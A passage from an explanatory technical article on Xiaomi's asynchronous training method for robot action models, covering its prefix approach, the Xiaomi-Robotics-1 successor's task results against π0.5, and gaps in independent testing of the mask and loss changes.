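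A prefix is a reasonable choice for this purpose, but it doesn't correct for old images. This weakness is modest at a delay of three steps but would grow on a slower computer. Xiaomi could combine the prefix with A2C2, whose correction network works on top of an unchanged model. Agouzoul considers such combinations promising but didn't test them thoroughly.

### What Xiaomi kept in its next model

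*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the July 2026 successor, still uses five flow-matching steps. Xiaomi adapted the model to four new tasks using what the technical report calls the asynchronous training recipe of Xiaomi-Robotics-0. That suggests Xiaomi kept the prefix and the measures against copying, but the report doesn't mention the prefix or the Λ-shape mask. It also gives no latency and doesn't compare asynchronous with synchronous execution.

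Shu and colleagues measured a delay of 133 milliseconds for this model, which would be four control steps at 30 steps a second. If Xiaomi still trains with prefixes of up to six actions, the training covers that delay and up to two more steps.

The four tasks were packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box. With 36 hours of demonstrations in total, the new model succeeded in 75% of its 40 trials, and π0.5 in 40%. The new model's predecessor, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, had the same asynchronous training but never completed the laundry task with this amount of data, while the new model completed it in 80% of trials. Xiaomi attributes the improvement to the far larger amount of data in the new model's general training.

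### Outside tests of Xiaomi's remedies

The comparisons by Agouzoul and by Jiang and colleagues both include training-time RTC, the method Xiaomi started from, but not the mask, position offset or loss weighting that Xiaomi added. The only published evidence that these additions help comes from Xiaomi's own Lego and towel tests.

Other laboratories have what they need to run such a test. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* has had public post-training code since April, and Agouzoul has released the programs for both benchmarks. The Kinetix program isn't suitable for testing the mask, because its small network mixes information between actions without attention. The LIBERO program runs SmolVLA, which does use attention, so researchers could add the mask there. They would also have to move objects during a trial or make the robot miss some grasps, since copying the old movement does little harm while everything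 goes to plan.
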